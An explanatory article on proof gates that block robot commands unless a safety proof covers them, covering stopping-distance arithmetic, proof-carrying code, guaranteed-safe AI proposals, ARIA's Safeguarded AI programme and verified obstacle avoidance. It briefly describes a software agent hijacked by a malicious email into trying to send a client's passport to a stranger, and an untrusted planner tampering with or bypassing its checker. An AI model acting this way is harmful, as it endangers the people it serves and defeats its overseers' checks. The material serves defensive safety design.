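# Proof-Gated Actuation: Requiring a Verified Safety Proof Before a Robot Moves

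## What a proof gate is

A proof gate is a component that sits between a robot's decision-making software and its motors and blocks any command it cannot confirm is safe. A person or program proves a mathematical statement such as "the robot can stop before it reaches the nearest obstacle", and the gate allows a movement only if that statement covers it. The idea combines two older practices, formal verification (proving things about software) and runtime monitoring (checking a system's behaviour against a rule while the system runs).

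Much of the current interest in proof gates comes from robots that use a large learned model to choose their movements, because nobody can fully inspect such a model and even a good one errs often enough to matter. *What "Safe Robot" Means* (Rachman, Lemon and Brady, 2026) gives the example of a robot that makes 10,000 movements a day and acts as intended 99% of the time, which results in 100 mistakes a day.

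### One command on its way to the motors

*Silent Failures in Physical AI* (Barak Or, 2026), a literature review whose author runs a company in the field, gives the example of a mobile robot in a warehouse aisle. The robot is told to "move to the target pallet", and a learned model turns this instruction into a velocity command, such as forward at 1.2 metres per second. This model is the proposer, the untrusted software that suggests the next action. The command then goes to the checker, a small program that applies one rule, called the safety property: the robot must be able to stop within the stretch of floor that its sensors have reliably shown to be clear.

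The distance needed to stop is

*d* = *vτ* + *v*²/(2*a*) + *m*

where *v* is the speed, *τ* the delay between sensing and braking, *a* the deceleration under braking and *m* a safety margin. With a delay of 0.25 seconds, a deceleration of 1.6 m/s² and a margin of 0.2 m, the robot covers 0.30 m before the brakes bite and 0.45 m while braking, which makes 0.95 m with the margin. Something blocks part of the sensors' view, so only 0.8 m of floor counts as reliably clear. The checker refuses the command, and nothing reaches the actuators, the parts (motors, brakes, valves) that turn commands into motion or force.

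When a gate refuses a command, the robot uses a fallback, which may be a controlled stop, a switch to a simpler backup controller or a call to a human operator. A gate may also modify the command instead of refusing it. For example, it could slow the same movement to 1.0 m/s, which would pass because the same sum comes to 0.76 m.

A gate can go wrong in two ways. If the hidden floor was in fact empty, the refusal was a false stop, and the robot lost a few seconds. The worse error is a false pass, in which the gate allows a dangerous command. In Or's example, an out-of-date map makes the aisle look clear when it isn't, so the checker passes a dangerous command even though its arithmetic is correct. He proposes a further check on whether the evidence about the robot's surroundings is good enough to act on.

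### Proofs and tests

Formal verification establishes whether a description of a system satisfies a specification written in logic. Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis (2025), in *Safe-ROS*, distinguish two approaches. In deductive verification, a person or a program logically derives the specification from the description. In model checking, a program automatically works through the behaviours that the description allows, looking for one that violates the specification. Azaiez, Anisi and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Formal Methods for Autonomous Robots*, count runtime verification as a third approach. They also quote Edsger Dijkstra's 1969 remark that testing shows the presence of bugs, never their absence.

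A tester can drive the warehouse robot towards a stack of boxes at 0.4, 0.7 and 1.0 m/s and watch it stop each time, but those tests don't show whether it would stop at 0.83 m/s. The proof covers every speed from zero to 1.0 m/s. Every term in the stopping formula either grows with speed or stays fixed, so no speed in that range needs more than the 0.76 m required at 1.0 m/s.

It covers them only within the world model, the mathematical description of the robot and its surroundings. If the floor is wet and the brakes manage only 0.8 m/s², the robot needs 0.875 m to stop from 1.0 m/s and hits anything 0.8 m ahead. The theorem is still true, but it assumes stronger braking than the robot can achieve on the wet floor.

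Testing has the advantage of not depending on a model in that way, but for rare accidents it takes an enormous amount of driving. Jackson, Richmond and colleagues (2021), in *Certified Control*, cite an estimate that autonomous cars would have to drive 275 million miles to show with 95% confidence that their fatality rate is below the human rate of one per 100 million miles. They add that any change to the code invalidates the record.

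A gate's proofs also have to be sound. A method of proof is sound if it never proves a false statement, and a checker is sound if every piece of evidence it accepts establishes the safety property in the model. Soundness therefore rules out false passes, as far as the model is accurate. It doesn't prevent false stops, since even a gate that refuses every command is sound.

### Why checking can be cheaper than finding

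Finding two smaller whole numbers that multiply to give 1,022,117 takes 169 attempts if you try the primes in order. The answer is 1,009 × 1,013, and checking it takes one multiplication. Finding factors quickly becomes much harder than checking them as the numbers grow. For numbers several hundred digits long, of the sort used in cryptography, nobody has published a practical way to find the factors on an ordinary computer, but multiplying them is still easy.

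In robot planning, checking a plan is often easier than finding one. A planner may try thousands of routes through a cluttered room before it finds a good one, but a program can check the chosen route by measuring only that route against the obstacles. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) links this gap to the P versus NP question, the open problem of whether every puzzle whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. Most computer scientists expect the answer to be no, though nobody has proved it. A proof gate only needs the gap to exist for the particular safety property it enforces, so it doesn't depend on a general proof.

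A second benefit is that a checker can enforce rules for which no algorithm can decide, in every case, whether an action complies. Ciliberto and colleagues observe that this is possible because the checker only has to follow the steps of the proof it is given. The proposer has to find that proof, and if it cannot, the action does not happen, even if it was safe.

A proof gate keeps the huge learned planner out of the trusted base, which is everything that must work correctly for the guarantee to hold. Anything outside the trusted base can fail, or act maliciously, without making the system unsafe. Jackson and colleagues give encryption as an example. If the programs at the two ends of a connection encrypt and decrypt correctly, none of the machines in between can read the message, so nobody has to verify those machines. The planner is in the same position as those machines. Verifying it may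 be infeasible, but verifying a short checker is realistic.

A robot's trusted base always includes more than the checker, though. The sensors that measured the 0.8 m are part of it, and so are the brakes. The designer also has to show that the proposer is outside the trusted base, with no way to tamper with the checker or to bypass it, for example by writing directly to the motor controller.

### Proof-carrying code

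The idea of having an untrusted party write a proof and a trusted party check it comes from operating systems. Applications can sometimes run much faster if a small piece of their code runs inside the kernel, the privileged core of the operating system, but a mistake there can corrupt the whole machine. *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking* (Necula and Lee, 1996) proposed that the kernel publish a safety policy and that the application attach to its code a formal proof that the code obeys the policy. *Proof-Carrying Code* (Necula, 1997) described the scheme in more technical detail and gave the theorems behind it.

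One of their examples is small enough to follow through. The kernel keeps a table in which each entry has two parts, a tag and a data word. A user's code may read both parts of its own entry, but it may write to the data word only if the tag is not zero. The kernel passes the code the address *r* of its entry, with the data word eight bytes further on, and the policy reads

read(*r*) ∧ read(*r* + 8) ∧ (mem(*r*) ≠ 0 ⇒ write(*r* + 8))

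Here read(*x*) and write(*x*) mean that reading or writing at address *x* is allowed, mem(*r*) is the content of the tag, ∧ means "and", and ⇒ means "implies".

The user, as code producer, runs a procedure that generates a formula from the program. This formula, called the verification condition, is true only if every read and write is allowed. The user then proves the formula and ships the proof with the code. The kernel, as code consumer, generates the formula again from the code it received and checks the proof against that, so the check doesn't depend on the producer's version of the formula. The proof is easy if the program tests the tag before writing, but no proof exists if the program skips the test, because write(*r* + 8) can't be derived from the policy without it.

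An attacker gains nothing by tampering with the code. A change to the code will almost certainly change the formula, so the old proof no longer matches it. Necula and Lee allow for one exception, in which a change passes the check because the altered code still obeys the policy and so does no harm.

The consumer must still trust the checker and the soundness of the policy. Necula chose a proof format with rules so simple that a naive checker takes only a couple of pages of code. He also proved his example policy sound, meaning that a program with a valid proof, started under the agreed conditions, reads only from permitted memory and, if it finishes, finishes in an acceptable state. Necula's later textbook chapter, also titled *Proof-Carrying Code*, describes a variant called foundational proof-carrying code, which minimizes the verifier that must be trusted but requires the producer to write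 far more detailed proofs. His own system uses a larger verifier to spare the producer some of that work.

The chapter also lists three things the consumer must establish: that the proof is acceptable in the agreed framework, that it concerns the consumer's own policy, and that it matches the actual code. Each has a counterpart in robotics. For example, a valid proof is useless to the warehouse robot if it covers a weaker rule than the one required, or a different command from the one being sent to the motors.

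In the original, the kernel checks a program once and can then run it any number of times, because the proof covers every situation the policy allows. A proof gate can't rely on one check in this way, because a robot's surroundings change while it works. If a forklift parks in an aisle after nine o'clock, a proof that the aisle was clear at nine doesn't show that the robot can safely enter it now. A proof gate therefore needs some way to tie its proof to the present moment.

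### Four things that go by the name of proof

Designers have tied a robot's movement to a safety proof in three different ways. A fourth kind of product is described in the same terms but doesn't prove safety.

The most common arrangement in robotics is probably to prove a theorem before deployment. An engineer proves that any command satisfying a certain condition is safe, and while the robot runs, a monitor only tests each command, or the robot's situation, against that condition. The stopping-distance check works this way, and so does the inspection robot that Benjumea and colleagues designed for nuclear sites. Ordinary, unverified navigation software drives the robot, and a small verified program stops it when an obstacle comes within 5 cm. The proofs cover the small program and its connection to the rest of the system, but not the low-level sensor processing or the messaging software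 that links the robot's parts.

Other systems compute a new proof for each movement. Before the robot starts, software verifies its planned trajectory, usually together with a way of stopping partway. For example, the guarantee in *Planning to Stop* (2026) covers one finite motion and includes a braking manoeuvre as a safe abort, provided that the controller carries out the motion it was given. *GARV* (2026) similarly checks high-level plans and returns either a certificate, valid relative to its model, or a route that would break the rule.

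A third design requires the untrusted proposer to supply a certificate with each action, containing data the checker can use to confirm that the action meets the safety property. This design is the most similar to proof-carrying code, and Jackson and colleagues apply it to cars. The proposer does the hard work of producing the evidence, so only the checker belongs to the trusted base, whereas fresh verification normally includes all of the gate's software for verifying trajectories.

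Ciliberto and colleagues use the same design for software agents, building on guaranteed-safe AI, the proposal to combine a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. In their example, a travel agent's software reads a malicious email and tries to send a client's passport to a stranger. The checker blocks the call without detecting the fraud, because nobody can prove that the stranger is the approved consulate.

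Other papers use "proof" to describe signatures and logs. *PCM* (2026), a "proof-carrying" protocol for messages between AI agents, acknowledges that its proof is a signed record, which holds only as far as the signer is trusted. In *Proof-Carrying Agent Actions* (2026), the certificate is a bundle of receipts, approvals and replay data. It helps an investigator establish afterwards who approved what, but contains no derivation showing that the action was safe.

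The forum post *Should robot software have execution authorization separate from deployment?* describes a robotics version, a tool that checks permits, software release and configuration just before a command goes out. The tool's maker says it does not replace emergency stops or functional safety, the engineering discipline that deals with hazards from malfunctioning equipment.

These tools are useful because a robot shouldn't accept commands from strangers. But a signature on the 1.2 m/s command would be valid, and the robot would still need 0.95 m to stop. Necula argued in 1997 that a signature rests on personal authority, and that even trusted people make mistakes or act maliciously.

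### Limiters, stop buttons and guardrails

A speed limiter compares the commanded speed with a fixed cap. With a cap of 1.5 m/s, the warehouse command passes even if a pallet is in the way. A cap low enough to be safe with only 0.3 m of clear floor would hold the robot to about 0.29 m/s, even in an empty aisle. A proof gate's limit changes with the clearance. The distinction between the two is not sharp, however. If an engineer proves that a particular cap is safe everywhere in a particular hall, the limiter can fairly be called a very simple proof gate.

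An emergency stop halts the robot after a person or a sensor has noticed trouble. It doesn't check the command beforehand, and it can come too late. Jackson and colleagues make the same point about automatic emergency braking, the radar system in many cars that brakes when the vehicle ahead is too close. A proof gate checks the command before the robot moves, which is better when the model the proof relies on is right. If that model is wrong, the emergency stop may be the only protection left, so a robot with a gate still needs one.

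Language-model guardrails screen text, often with another learned model that looks for harmful requests. Such a filter can approve an instruction that ends in a collision, as in Or's example, "Move to the target pallet," which is harmless as text. The proposer's confidence doesn't show that a movement is safe either, because a high probability under the model is not evidence about floors and brakes. Researchers can measure how often a learned filter resists attack, but they cannot show that it always will.

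Guardrails catch hazards that a stopping-distance proof cannot. For example, a gate that checks only stopping distance would let the robot carry a lit candle into a paint store if it drove slowly enough to stop in time.

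## Guaranteed-safe AI proposals and where they stand

A gate could stop the robot with the candle only if its safety property covered fire as well as collisions. Researchers who work on guaranteed-safe AI want much broader properties, and some want every dangerous machine in the world to enforce such a property. They set out the main proposals in 2023 and 2024, and a British government agency has backed a £59 million programme that started from the same ideas.

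### Tegmark and Omohundro's provable contracts

In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) want to keep control of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people at most kinds of mental work. They argue that proof remains a safeguard however clever the machine becomes, because no intelligence can prove a false theorem and a simple program can check a proof. One verifier for Metamath, a formal language for mathematics, is only 300 lines of Python.

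One of the plan's four parts, proof-carrying code, is Necula's scheme on a much larger scale. People would write the specification with help from AI, and AI would write the program and the proof but never the checker. Necula's example policy concerned computer memory, whereas Tegmark and Omohundro hope for programs that provably never lie or invent bioweapons. They expect most of the finished programs won't be neural networks, which they consider too messy to verify. A network would learn a skill, and other AI tools would extract that skill and rewrite it as ordinary code with a proof attached. They also allow for leaving the network in place, as a proof gate does, and suggest requiring even an inscrutable AI to supply a safety proof for each action it recommends.

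A provable contract is a rule about physical actions. Secure hardware checks the rule before an action happens. The idea is modeled on the smart contract, a blockchain program that carries out a transaction only if certain conditions hold. A provable contract might require a valid signature, a proof attached to a piece of code, or both. Any device governed by a provable contract, such as a drone or a DNA synthesizer, counts as provably compliant hardware. Meta-contracts are rules about contracts. For example, one might set a voting procedure for changing a drone's contract. The highest-level meta-contracts might encode basic human values.

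In one scenario, terrorists use AI to design a virus, hire a laboratory to make it and release it from drones over a crowded area. In the infrastructure that Tegmark and Omohundro imagine, the laboratory's DNA synthesizer wouldn't run without a proof of safety, and the drones' control systems wouldn't let them fly without one.

They suggest hardware that works only inside a permitted area, and a simple contract for the drone could use this idea, though they don't write one out. Suppose a drone may fly only over one farm. Its flight software plans a route and proves that, in a model of the drone's flight and the day's wind, the route stays inside the farm's boundary. A secure chip checks the proof, confirms the starting position with a trusted GPS receiver, and only then lets current reach the rotors. If the farmer buys another field, the meta-contract determines who may redraw the boundary.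 This contract would keep the drone away from the nearest town but wouldn't restrict what it sprays over the farm.

Tegmark and Omohundro acknowledge that some components of the plan don't exist yet. The open problems they list include a mathematical framework for provably compliant hardware, proofs that a device will detect every physically possible attack, and sensors whose readings are provably valid. So in 2023 proof checkers were already available, but the farm drone's chip and GPS receiver were still research problems.

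They also argue that no other approach can guarantee control of AGI. Gödel's completeness theorem establishes that any statement true in every model of a theory has a proof. Since a computer has finitely many states, they reason, if a safety property has no proof, then something can violate it, and a powerful enough adversary may find out how. The argument is fair, but it doesn't show that anyone can find the proof in a reasonable time, and it applies less well to physical conditions such as wind than to the drone's computer.

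### A definition with room for probabilities

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gives a single definition that covers this plan and several similar ones. Its 17 co-authors include Tegmark, Omohundro and the well-known AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell.

Under the guaranteed-safe AI proposals, a system must come with a quantitative safety guarantee, produced from a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The specification plays the same role as a gate's safety property, and should encode how much risk society accepts, ideally after public deliberation. The verifier has to show, with a proof or a numerical bound, that the system meets the specification in the world model. The world model should cover every future effect that matters to the specification. Where it can't be exact, it should include more possibilities than can really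 occur, so that it errs toward caution.

The guarantee can be probabilistic. A robot would qualify if its verifier proved that the robot had less than a one-in-a-million chance per hour of striking someone. An estimate of the risk can also qualify if it converges on a true bound with more computation. The definition covers both verification before deployment and checks during operation, so a proof gate is one way to meet it.

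Doubt about the world model can enter the guarantee as a number. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple case, in which the model is wrong with probability at most *ε* at each step and a proof shows that the system is safe in the model for *n* steps. The system is then safe in reality with probability at least

(1 − *ε*)ⁿ

If a robot makes 10,000 movements a day and its world model fails for at most one movement in a million, the guarantee is 99% for one day but only about 37% for 100 days. The robot may do much better, since the formula gives a lower limit. The proof reduces the need for testing but does not remove it, because somebody still has to justify the one-in-a-million figure. Doing so by trial with 95% confidence would take about 3 million movements without a failure, or 300 days of work for one robot.

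Dalrymple and colleagues recommend checking, while the system runs, for signs that the world model is inaccurate. If signs appear, the system needs a trustworthy fallback, because switching off the controller of a moving car would be dangerous. In their autonomous-car example, the backup system follows a smaller set of safety rules and assumes less about the road. They also suggest approving a system for a limited period, which leaves the verifier with less to prove. When the period ends, the system must pass verification again or move to a safe state.

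### Grading a speed rule and a household humanoid

The definition admits very different strengths of evidence, so Dalrymple and colleagues grade each component on a scale of its own.

World models run from level 0 to level 5. Level 0 has no explicit model, and level 1 uses a trained black-box simulator. Level 2 uses a machine-learned causal model that people can test against known science, and level 3 uses a causal model that human experts have fully audited. Level 4 uses a model that has been formally verified as a sound simplification of physical law. Level 5 needs no world model because the specification holds in every possible world.

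Safety specifications are graded from level 0 to level 7. Level 0 has no specification, level 1 relies on the intuitions of human judges, and level 2 uses a rule in ordinary language that a black-box AI interprets. Level 3 is a hand-written formal rule for a limited property. At level 4, the rule is written in logic, but neural networks decide what some of its terms refer to, such as which shapes in an image are people. At level 5, AI writes the parts of the rule and people audit them. Level 6 is a comprehensive hand-written specification, and level 7 encodes everything that people might want in any situation.

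The scale for verifiers is the longest, from 0 to 10. Levels 1 to 3 are kinds of testing, and levels 4 and 5 use fuzzing, in which a program keeps adjusting the system's inputs to make it fail. Methods at levels 6 and 7 would cover every case if they could run forever. Level 8 adds a figure for how much remains uncovered after a finite time, level 9 gives a sound limit on the probability of failure, and level 10 requires a proof short enough for people to read and check. Dalrymple and colleagues think a strong guarantee needs level 8 or above.

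From their descriptions, we can roughly place the warehouse robot's stopping rule and a humanoid that helps people at home, although they don't grade individual robots themselves.

| | Stopping rule for a warehouse robot | Household humanoid with a learned controller |
|---|---|---|
| World model (0–5) | 3, arguably 4: a short equation that engineers can audit | 1 or 2: a learned model of homes and people |
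| Safety specification (0–7) | 3: one limited, hand-written rule | 4 for rules about recognised people and objects; 6 for "no harm to people" |
| Verifier (0–10) | 10: a proof of a few lines | 1 to 5: tests and automated searches for failures |

Dalrymple and colleagues would put a hand-built world model at level 4 or 5, which seems high for the stopping rule. The equation follows from Newton's mechanics, but the deceleration of 1.6 m/s² is a measurement that may not hold on a wet floor. The rule reaches the top of the verifier scale largely because it requires so little, and that score can't make up for a weak world model.

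Dalrymple and colleagues' possible applications include a humanoid, which is closer to what people want from a robot. It would clean, tidy and fetch things, adapt to the needs of the person it helps, and move around people without harming them. They describe its specification, its world model and a controller built on vision-language models (networks that take images and text as input), but they don't say how a verifier would work.

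The first difficulty is defining harm, because a humanoid that hands over a kitchen knife may be helping a cook or endangering a toddler. Dalrymple and colleagues note that designers can sometimes write a rule for the whole system even when they can't specify its parts. For example, "the arm never touches a person while moving faster than a certain speed" is a precise rule, although nobody can write down exactly which images contain a person.

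The humanoid's controller would also keep learning in the home, so a proof about its network would no longer apply once the network changed. A proof gate avoids this problem if its guarantee doesn't depend on the network.

Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone can build a model of human behaviour that is both accurate and easy to understand, so they suggest that the world model list a range of things a person might do, without predicting which. The verifier then has to show that the robot is safe for every listed action. If a person might walk in any direction at 1.6 m/s and the robot takes half a second to stop, the person can cover 0.8 m in that time, and the robot has to allow for this on top of its own stopping distance. A robot that kept this distance would keep stopping unnecessarily in a narrow kitchen and could never hand anyone a cup. A useful humanoid needs a finer rule that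 allows slow, gentle contact, which takes more work to write and to prove.

Dalrymple and colleagues expect that location limits, remote kill switches, and verified sensors and actuators may be feasible even if the most ambitious plans fail. A gate that limits only the humanoid's arm speed would be a similar partial success.

### ARIA's gatekeeper programme

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds high-risk research for the British government, made Dalrymple the first director of its Safeguarded AI programme. Dalrymple (2024) published the programme's original thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, in February of that year. The programme aimed to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical domains under mathematical guarantees. Success was meant to build agreement that developers should deploy powerful AI only through a "gatekeeper", a framework that verifies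 the AI's output before anyone relies on it.

ARIA divided the work into tools for writing world models and checking proofs, machine learning to make AI good at using those tools, and applications. For the applications, ARIA (2024) offered £5.4 million to ten teams in a first phase and planned to spend £8.4 million on a second about a year later. According to a copy of the notice in Stotles' *Safeguarded AI*, the first-phase teams were to study what customers needed, which might include collecting data and designing tests for controllers. Only the two to four groups in the second phase would apply the programme's tools to their domains, so the first phase didn't require any team to put a gatekeeper in charge of a machine.

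The machine-learning part ended first. ARIA had advertised a single £18 million grant with a deadline of 1 October 2025, but it dropped the competition shortly before applications closed and put the money into tooling. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, an interview from November 2025, Dalrymple said that every leading AI model of the past year had been more capable than he had expected. He thought that ordinary commercial models would soon acquire most of the skills the grant was meant to develop, and that he would probably have chosen none of the applicants.

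In the first months of 2026, ARIA also dropped the second-phase call for cyber-physical applications, in which software controls physical or operational processes. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme page, the applications were meant to demonstrate a safer way of deploying AI than general-purpose chat access, when ARIA thought developers might not make high-risk AI openly available. AI then advanced faster than ARIA had projected, and ARIA concluded that this hypothesis was false. It decided it could achieve more by broadening the tools and turning to cybersecurity, where it saw the most urgent need. In the interview, Dalrymple had also cited the much faster feedback in information technology.

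Dalrymple became a technical adviser, and Nora Ammann, who had helped run the programme from the start, took over as director. In the new thesis of May 2026, *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann adds a political reason for the change. She considers timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely than before, so the programme now focuses on making society more resilient.

The teams never reached the stage of trying a gatekeeper on a physical system, so none of these reasons is a finding that gatekeepers fail there. In its call for application teams, ARIA wrote that the programme's success would depend on showing that its gatekeeper worked in a safety-critical domain. The second phase would have been that demonstration for cyber-physical systems, so the programme offers little evidence either way about proof gates for robots.

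### What the teams have delivered

ARIA let the first-phase application projects run to their scheduled end and considered extensions for a few that had made exceptional progress. It has highlighted the results of SAILS, a team from the start-up HASH that works on pharmaceutical supply chains. The team interviewed more than 80 people in the industry, built a library and mathematical models of supply-chain processes, and identified the most promising uses for the programme's methods. ARIA says the team is working with industrial partners to build and test AI products, so the products were still under development in mid-2026.

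The University of Oxford's *SAGEflex project to address lack of rigorous AI safeguarding* describes another of the projects, which aims to have AI agents coordinate flexible supply and demand on the electricity grid. Grid operators won't adopt the learning method the researchers plan to use, because it offers no safety guarantees. The first objective in Power Systems Architecture Lab's *ARIA SAGEflex* is a graded set of test problems, which is useful groundwork but doesn't involve running a grid. ARIA's programme pages report no first-phase team that controlled a physical machine.

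Most of the tools are also unfinished. In August 2026, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page on theory listed 22 projects, 15 active and seven closed. Together they are meant to produce one dissertation-length definition of languages for world models, specifications, neural-network controllers and certificates. Some of the mathematics has already appeared. Ammann's reading list includes an April 2026 paper by two of the funded researchers, Matteo Capucci and David Jaz Myers, on combining Lyapunov functions, which engineers use as certificates that a system stays stable.

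The software for using those languages is at an earlier stage. ARIA (2025) set aside £14.2 million for 27- to 30-month projects on the platform and its user interfaces, due to start in June 2025. In May 2026, Ammann was still describing what the platform should eventually do. She wants it to store models and theorems that many AI agents can work on at once, and to be able to require a checked proof before accepting a change.

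The programme's work on cybersecurity has a stronger precedent in HACMS, an earlier American military research programme that put formally verified software on real vehicles, including a crewed helicopter. The verified components withstood sustained attacks by hired hackers. This doesn't show that the helicopter's movements were safe, but it matters for proof gates because similar software could stop a compromised planner from tampering with the checker.

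ARIA's first cybersecurity call closed on 1 July 2026. It sought teams to build and verify security-critical software, and others to attack it. A later version of ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page invites more builders to apply at any time. These builders will work in eight-week sprints, and a central team of attackers will test each system they verify. ARIA had not announced the winners of the first call when it published that invitation, so there were no results to judge. In November 2025, Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a verified firewall to protect connections between sites such as power stations and waterworks.

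Robotics appears in the May 2026 thesis only as "robotics in human environments", one entry in an appendix of possible domains that also includes medical devices and weather prediction. Ammann describes a general design that would suit a robot well, in which one certificate covers a main controller, a runtime monitor and a backup controller together. She leaves open whether ARIA will hold another call for applications in 2027. The programme is due to end that December, so a robotics team funded through such a call would have less than a year to build anything unless ARIA extended the deadline.

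## Proving a motion rule in advance and checking each command against it

Years before ARIA launched its programme, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Chalmers University of Technology put a proof gate on a small wheeled robot. Like the warehouse robot's gate, this one relies on a rule that people proved in advance.

*Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* (Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2017) develops a family of such rules, which extend the warehouse robot's stopping distance to robots that may speed up between decisions and to moving obstacles.

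### A controller that decides and a body that keeps moving

A robot's software makes decisions at intervals, perhaps ten times a second, but the robot keeps moving between them. A hybrid model describes both the decisions and the motion, because a sensible decision can still end in a collision if the next one comes too late.

Mitsch and colleagues write their model as a short program that runs in a loop. At the start of each pass, the controller may always choose to brake at full strength. If the robot is stationary, the controller may keep it there. It may also choose a new curve and accelerate, but only if the distance to the obstacle passes a test. The robot then moves according to differential equations, which describe how its position and speed change. It moves for any length of time up to *ε*, the longest possible gap between decisions, and then the loop starts again.

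The program deliberately leaves open which option the controller picks and which curve it follows. A proof about the program must hold for every choice, so it covers any planner that keeps to the three options, including a learned one. Similarly, the model uses an arbitrary point on an arbitrary obstacle, so the proof also covers the nearest one.

The researchers proved nearly all their theorems in KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for hybrid models. A typical theorem is that if the robot starts at rest and clear of obstacles, it is still clear of them after every run of the program.

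### Why the robot can always brake in time

"The robot hasn't hit anything" is too weak a statement to carry a proof from one pass of the loop to the next, since it is also true of a robot that is 1 cm from a wall at full speed. The proof needs an invariant, a condition that is true at the start and stays true through every pass. For a fixed obstacle at distance *D*, the invariant is

*D* > *v*²/(2*b*)

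where *v* is the robot's speed and *b* its deceleration under braking. In words, the robot always has enough room to brake. The proof shows that each of the controller's options preserves this condition, and the argument is easiest to follow for a robot driving straight at the obstacle.

Suppose the robot brakes for *t* seconds. It covers *vt* − *bt*²/2, and *D* shrinks by that amount. Its speed falls to *v* − *bt*, so the distance it still needs to stop is (*v* − *bt*)²/(2*b*), which equals *v*²/(2*b*) − (*vt* − *bt*²/2). Both sides of the inequality have shrunk by the same amount, so it still holds. If the robot stays where it is, neither side changes.

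Acceleration is the risky option. The robot may gain speed at a rate of up to *A* for the whole interval *ε* before the controller can change its mind. In that time it covers *vε* + *Aε*²/2 and reaches a speed of *v* + *Aε*, from which it must still be able to stop. It therefore needs

*D* > *vε* + *Aε*²/2 + (*v* + *Aε*)²/(2*b*)

which rearranges to the clearance condition that Mitsch and colleagues give:

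*D* > *v*²/(2*b*) + (*A*/*b* + 1)(*Aε*²/2 + *εv*)

If the distance fails this test, the robot brakes, which preserves the invariant.

Suppose a robot is driving at 1.5 m/s, brakes at 2 m/s², accelerates at up to 1 m/s² and makes a decision every 0.1 seconds. Before its next decision, it can travel up to 0.155 m and reach 1.6 m/s. It then needs 0.64 m to stop, for a total of 0.795 m.

Mitsch and colleagues based their model on the dynamic window algorithm, a 1997 method of obstacle avoidance. That algorithm requires only the braking distance *v*²/(2*b*), here 0.56 m, and doesn't account for the robot's reaction time. A programmer could easily miss the extra 0.23 m needed for the reaction time in testing, because the robot needs all of it only if it accelerates for a full interval just before it has to brake.

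Curved paths make the proof harder, because describing them with sines and cosines leads to arithmetic that no algorithm can always decide. So Mitsch and colleagues prove that the robot stays inside a square around its starting point, with each side as far from that point as the robot could drive in a straight line. They then require the full clearance along at least one of two fixed axes. This causes some unnecessary stops. An obstacle 1.1 m away on the diagonal is only 0.78 m away along each axis, so a robot that needs 0.80 m of clearance has to brake even though the straight-line distance is enough.

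The proof for fixed obstacles needed 12 lines of human guidance, which KeYmaera X expanded into about 30,000 steps in 89 seconds. The proof uses symbols for all quantities, so an engineer who fits better brakes only has to put a new number into the clearance condition.

A robot that never moves would satisfy this theorem, so Mitsch and colleagues also proved that their robot can reach a waypoint on an empty lane, and that it can get across an intersection if the crossing vehicle never drops below some minimum speed.

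### Who is to blame for a collision

The theorem above establishes static safety, which means the robot never touches a stationary obstacle. Any collision would be the robot's fault, because nothing else moves.

With people and forklifts around, no robot can promise to avoid all contact, since somebody may walk into it while it stands in a corner. Passive safety promises only that no collision happens while the robot is moving. If something hits the robot while it is stationary, the blame falls on whoever was moving. The model assumes almost nothing about the obstacle except a top speed *V*. The obstacle may turn or reverse instantly, and it may head straight for the robot. The clearance condition becomes

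*D* > *v*²/(2*b*) + *Vv*/*b* + (*A*/*b* + 1)(*Aε*²/2 + *ε*(*v* + *V*))

The extra terms are the distance the obstacle can cover before the robot has stopped. The robot in the example may take 0.1 seconds to reach its next decision and 0.8 seconds to brake from 1.6 m/s. A person walking at 1.5 m/s covers 1.35 m in those 0.9 seconds, so the clearance grows from 0.80 m to about 2.15 m.

A passively safe robot may still stop directly in front of a forklift that has no room to brake. Under passive-friendly safety, it must stop early enough to leave the obstacle room to stop as well. This adds

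*V*²/(2*b*ₒ) + *Vτ*

where *b*ₒ is the obstacle's braking and *τ* its reaction time. For a forklift that travels at 1.5 m/s, brakes at 2 m/s² and has a driver who reacts in half a second, the extra room is 1.31 m and the total 3.46 m. If the driver has that room and doesn't use it, the driver is to blame. The theorem guarantees that the forklift can stop in time, but not that it will.

Mitsch and colleagues also define passive orientation safety, for structured places such as road lanes. The robot is responsible only for obstacles within its field of view, and it must be able to stop before it leaves the area it could see when it chose its curve. If a vehicle comes from outside this area and hits the robot from behind, the vehicle is at fault.

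The choice between these properties greatly affects how useful the robot is. Mitsch and colleagues calculated top speeds for a robot that accelerates and brakes at 1 m/s² and decides every 0.05 seconds. In a doorway with 0.25 m of clearance, it may drive at up to 0.61 m/s under static safety, but only 0.12 m/s under passive safety with people who may approach at 1 m/s. In a corridor with 1.25 m of clearance, the limits rise to 1.48 and 0.77 m/s. Another robot they considered is not allowed to enter the doorway because the obstacles are too fast for it.

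### What errors in sensing and braking cost

These conditions assume exact measurements of the robot's position and speed. Mitsch and colleagues also proved versions that allow each measurement to be off by any amount up to a fixed bound. If the robot's estimate of its position may be off by up to 10 cm, the required clearance grows by 10 cm. An error of the same size in the measured distance to an obstacle has the same effect, because the robot can treat every obstacle as 10 cm larger than it appears.

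Other errors have larger effects. The following figures come from putting the example robot's numbers into their formulas for passive safety, making one change at a time.

| Change to the example robot | Required clearance |
|---|---|
| None | 2.15 m |
| Position or range may be wrong by 0.1 m | 2.25 m |
| Speed may be wrong by 0.1 m/s | 2.31 m |
| Brakes may deliver only half their rated force | 3.99 m |
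| The gate checks the commanded acceleration, and the command is to hold a steady speed | 1.99 m |

The last row shows a less conservative rule. The basic rule assumes that the robot will accelerate as hard as it can, regardless of the command. Mitsch and colleagues proved that the gate can safely use the requested acceleration instead, which lets it accept some gentle commands that the basic rule would reject.

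The theorem guarantees safety only if the actual errors never exceed the assumed bounds. If an engineer sets a bound on range error that the sensor exceeds 5% of the time, the theorem supports only a probability of safety.

### Turning the proof into a test

The theorems apply to a model, but the real robot runs planning software on a physical floor and may not match that model. *ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) describes a method for deriving tests from a proved model, which the robot can use to check whether its behaviour still fits the model.

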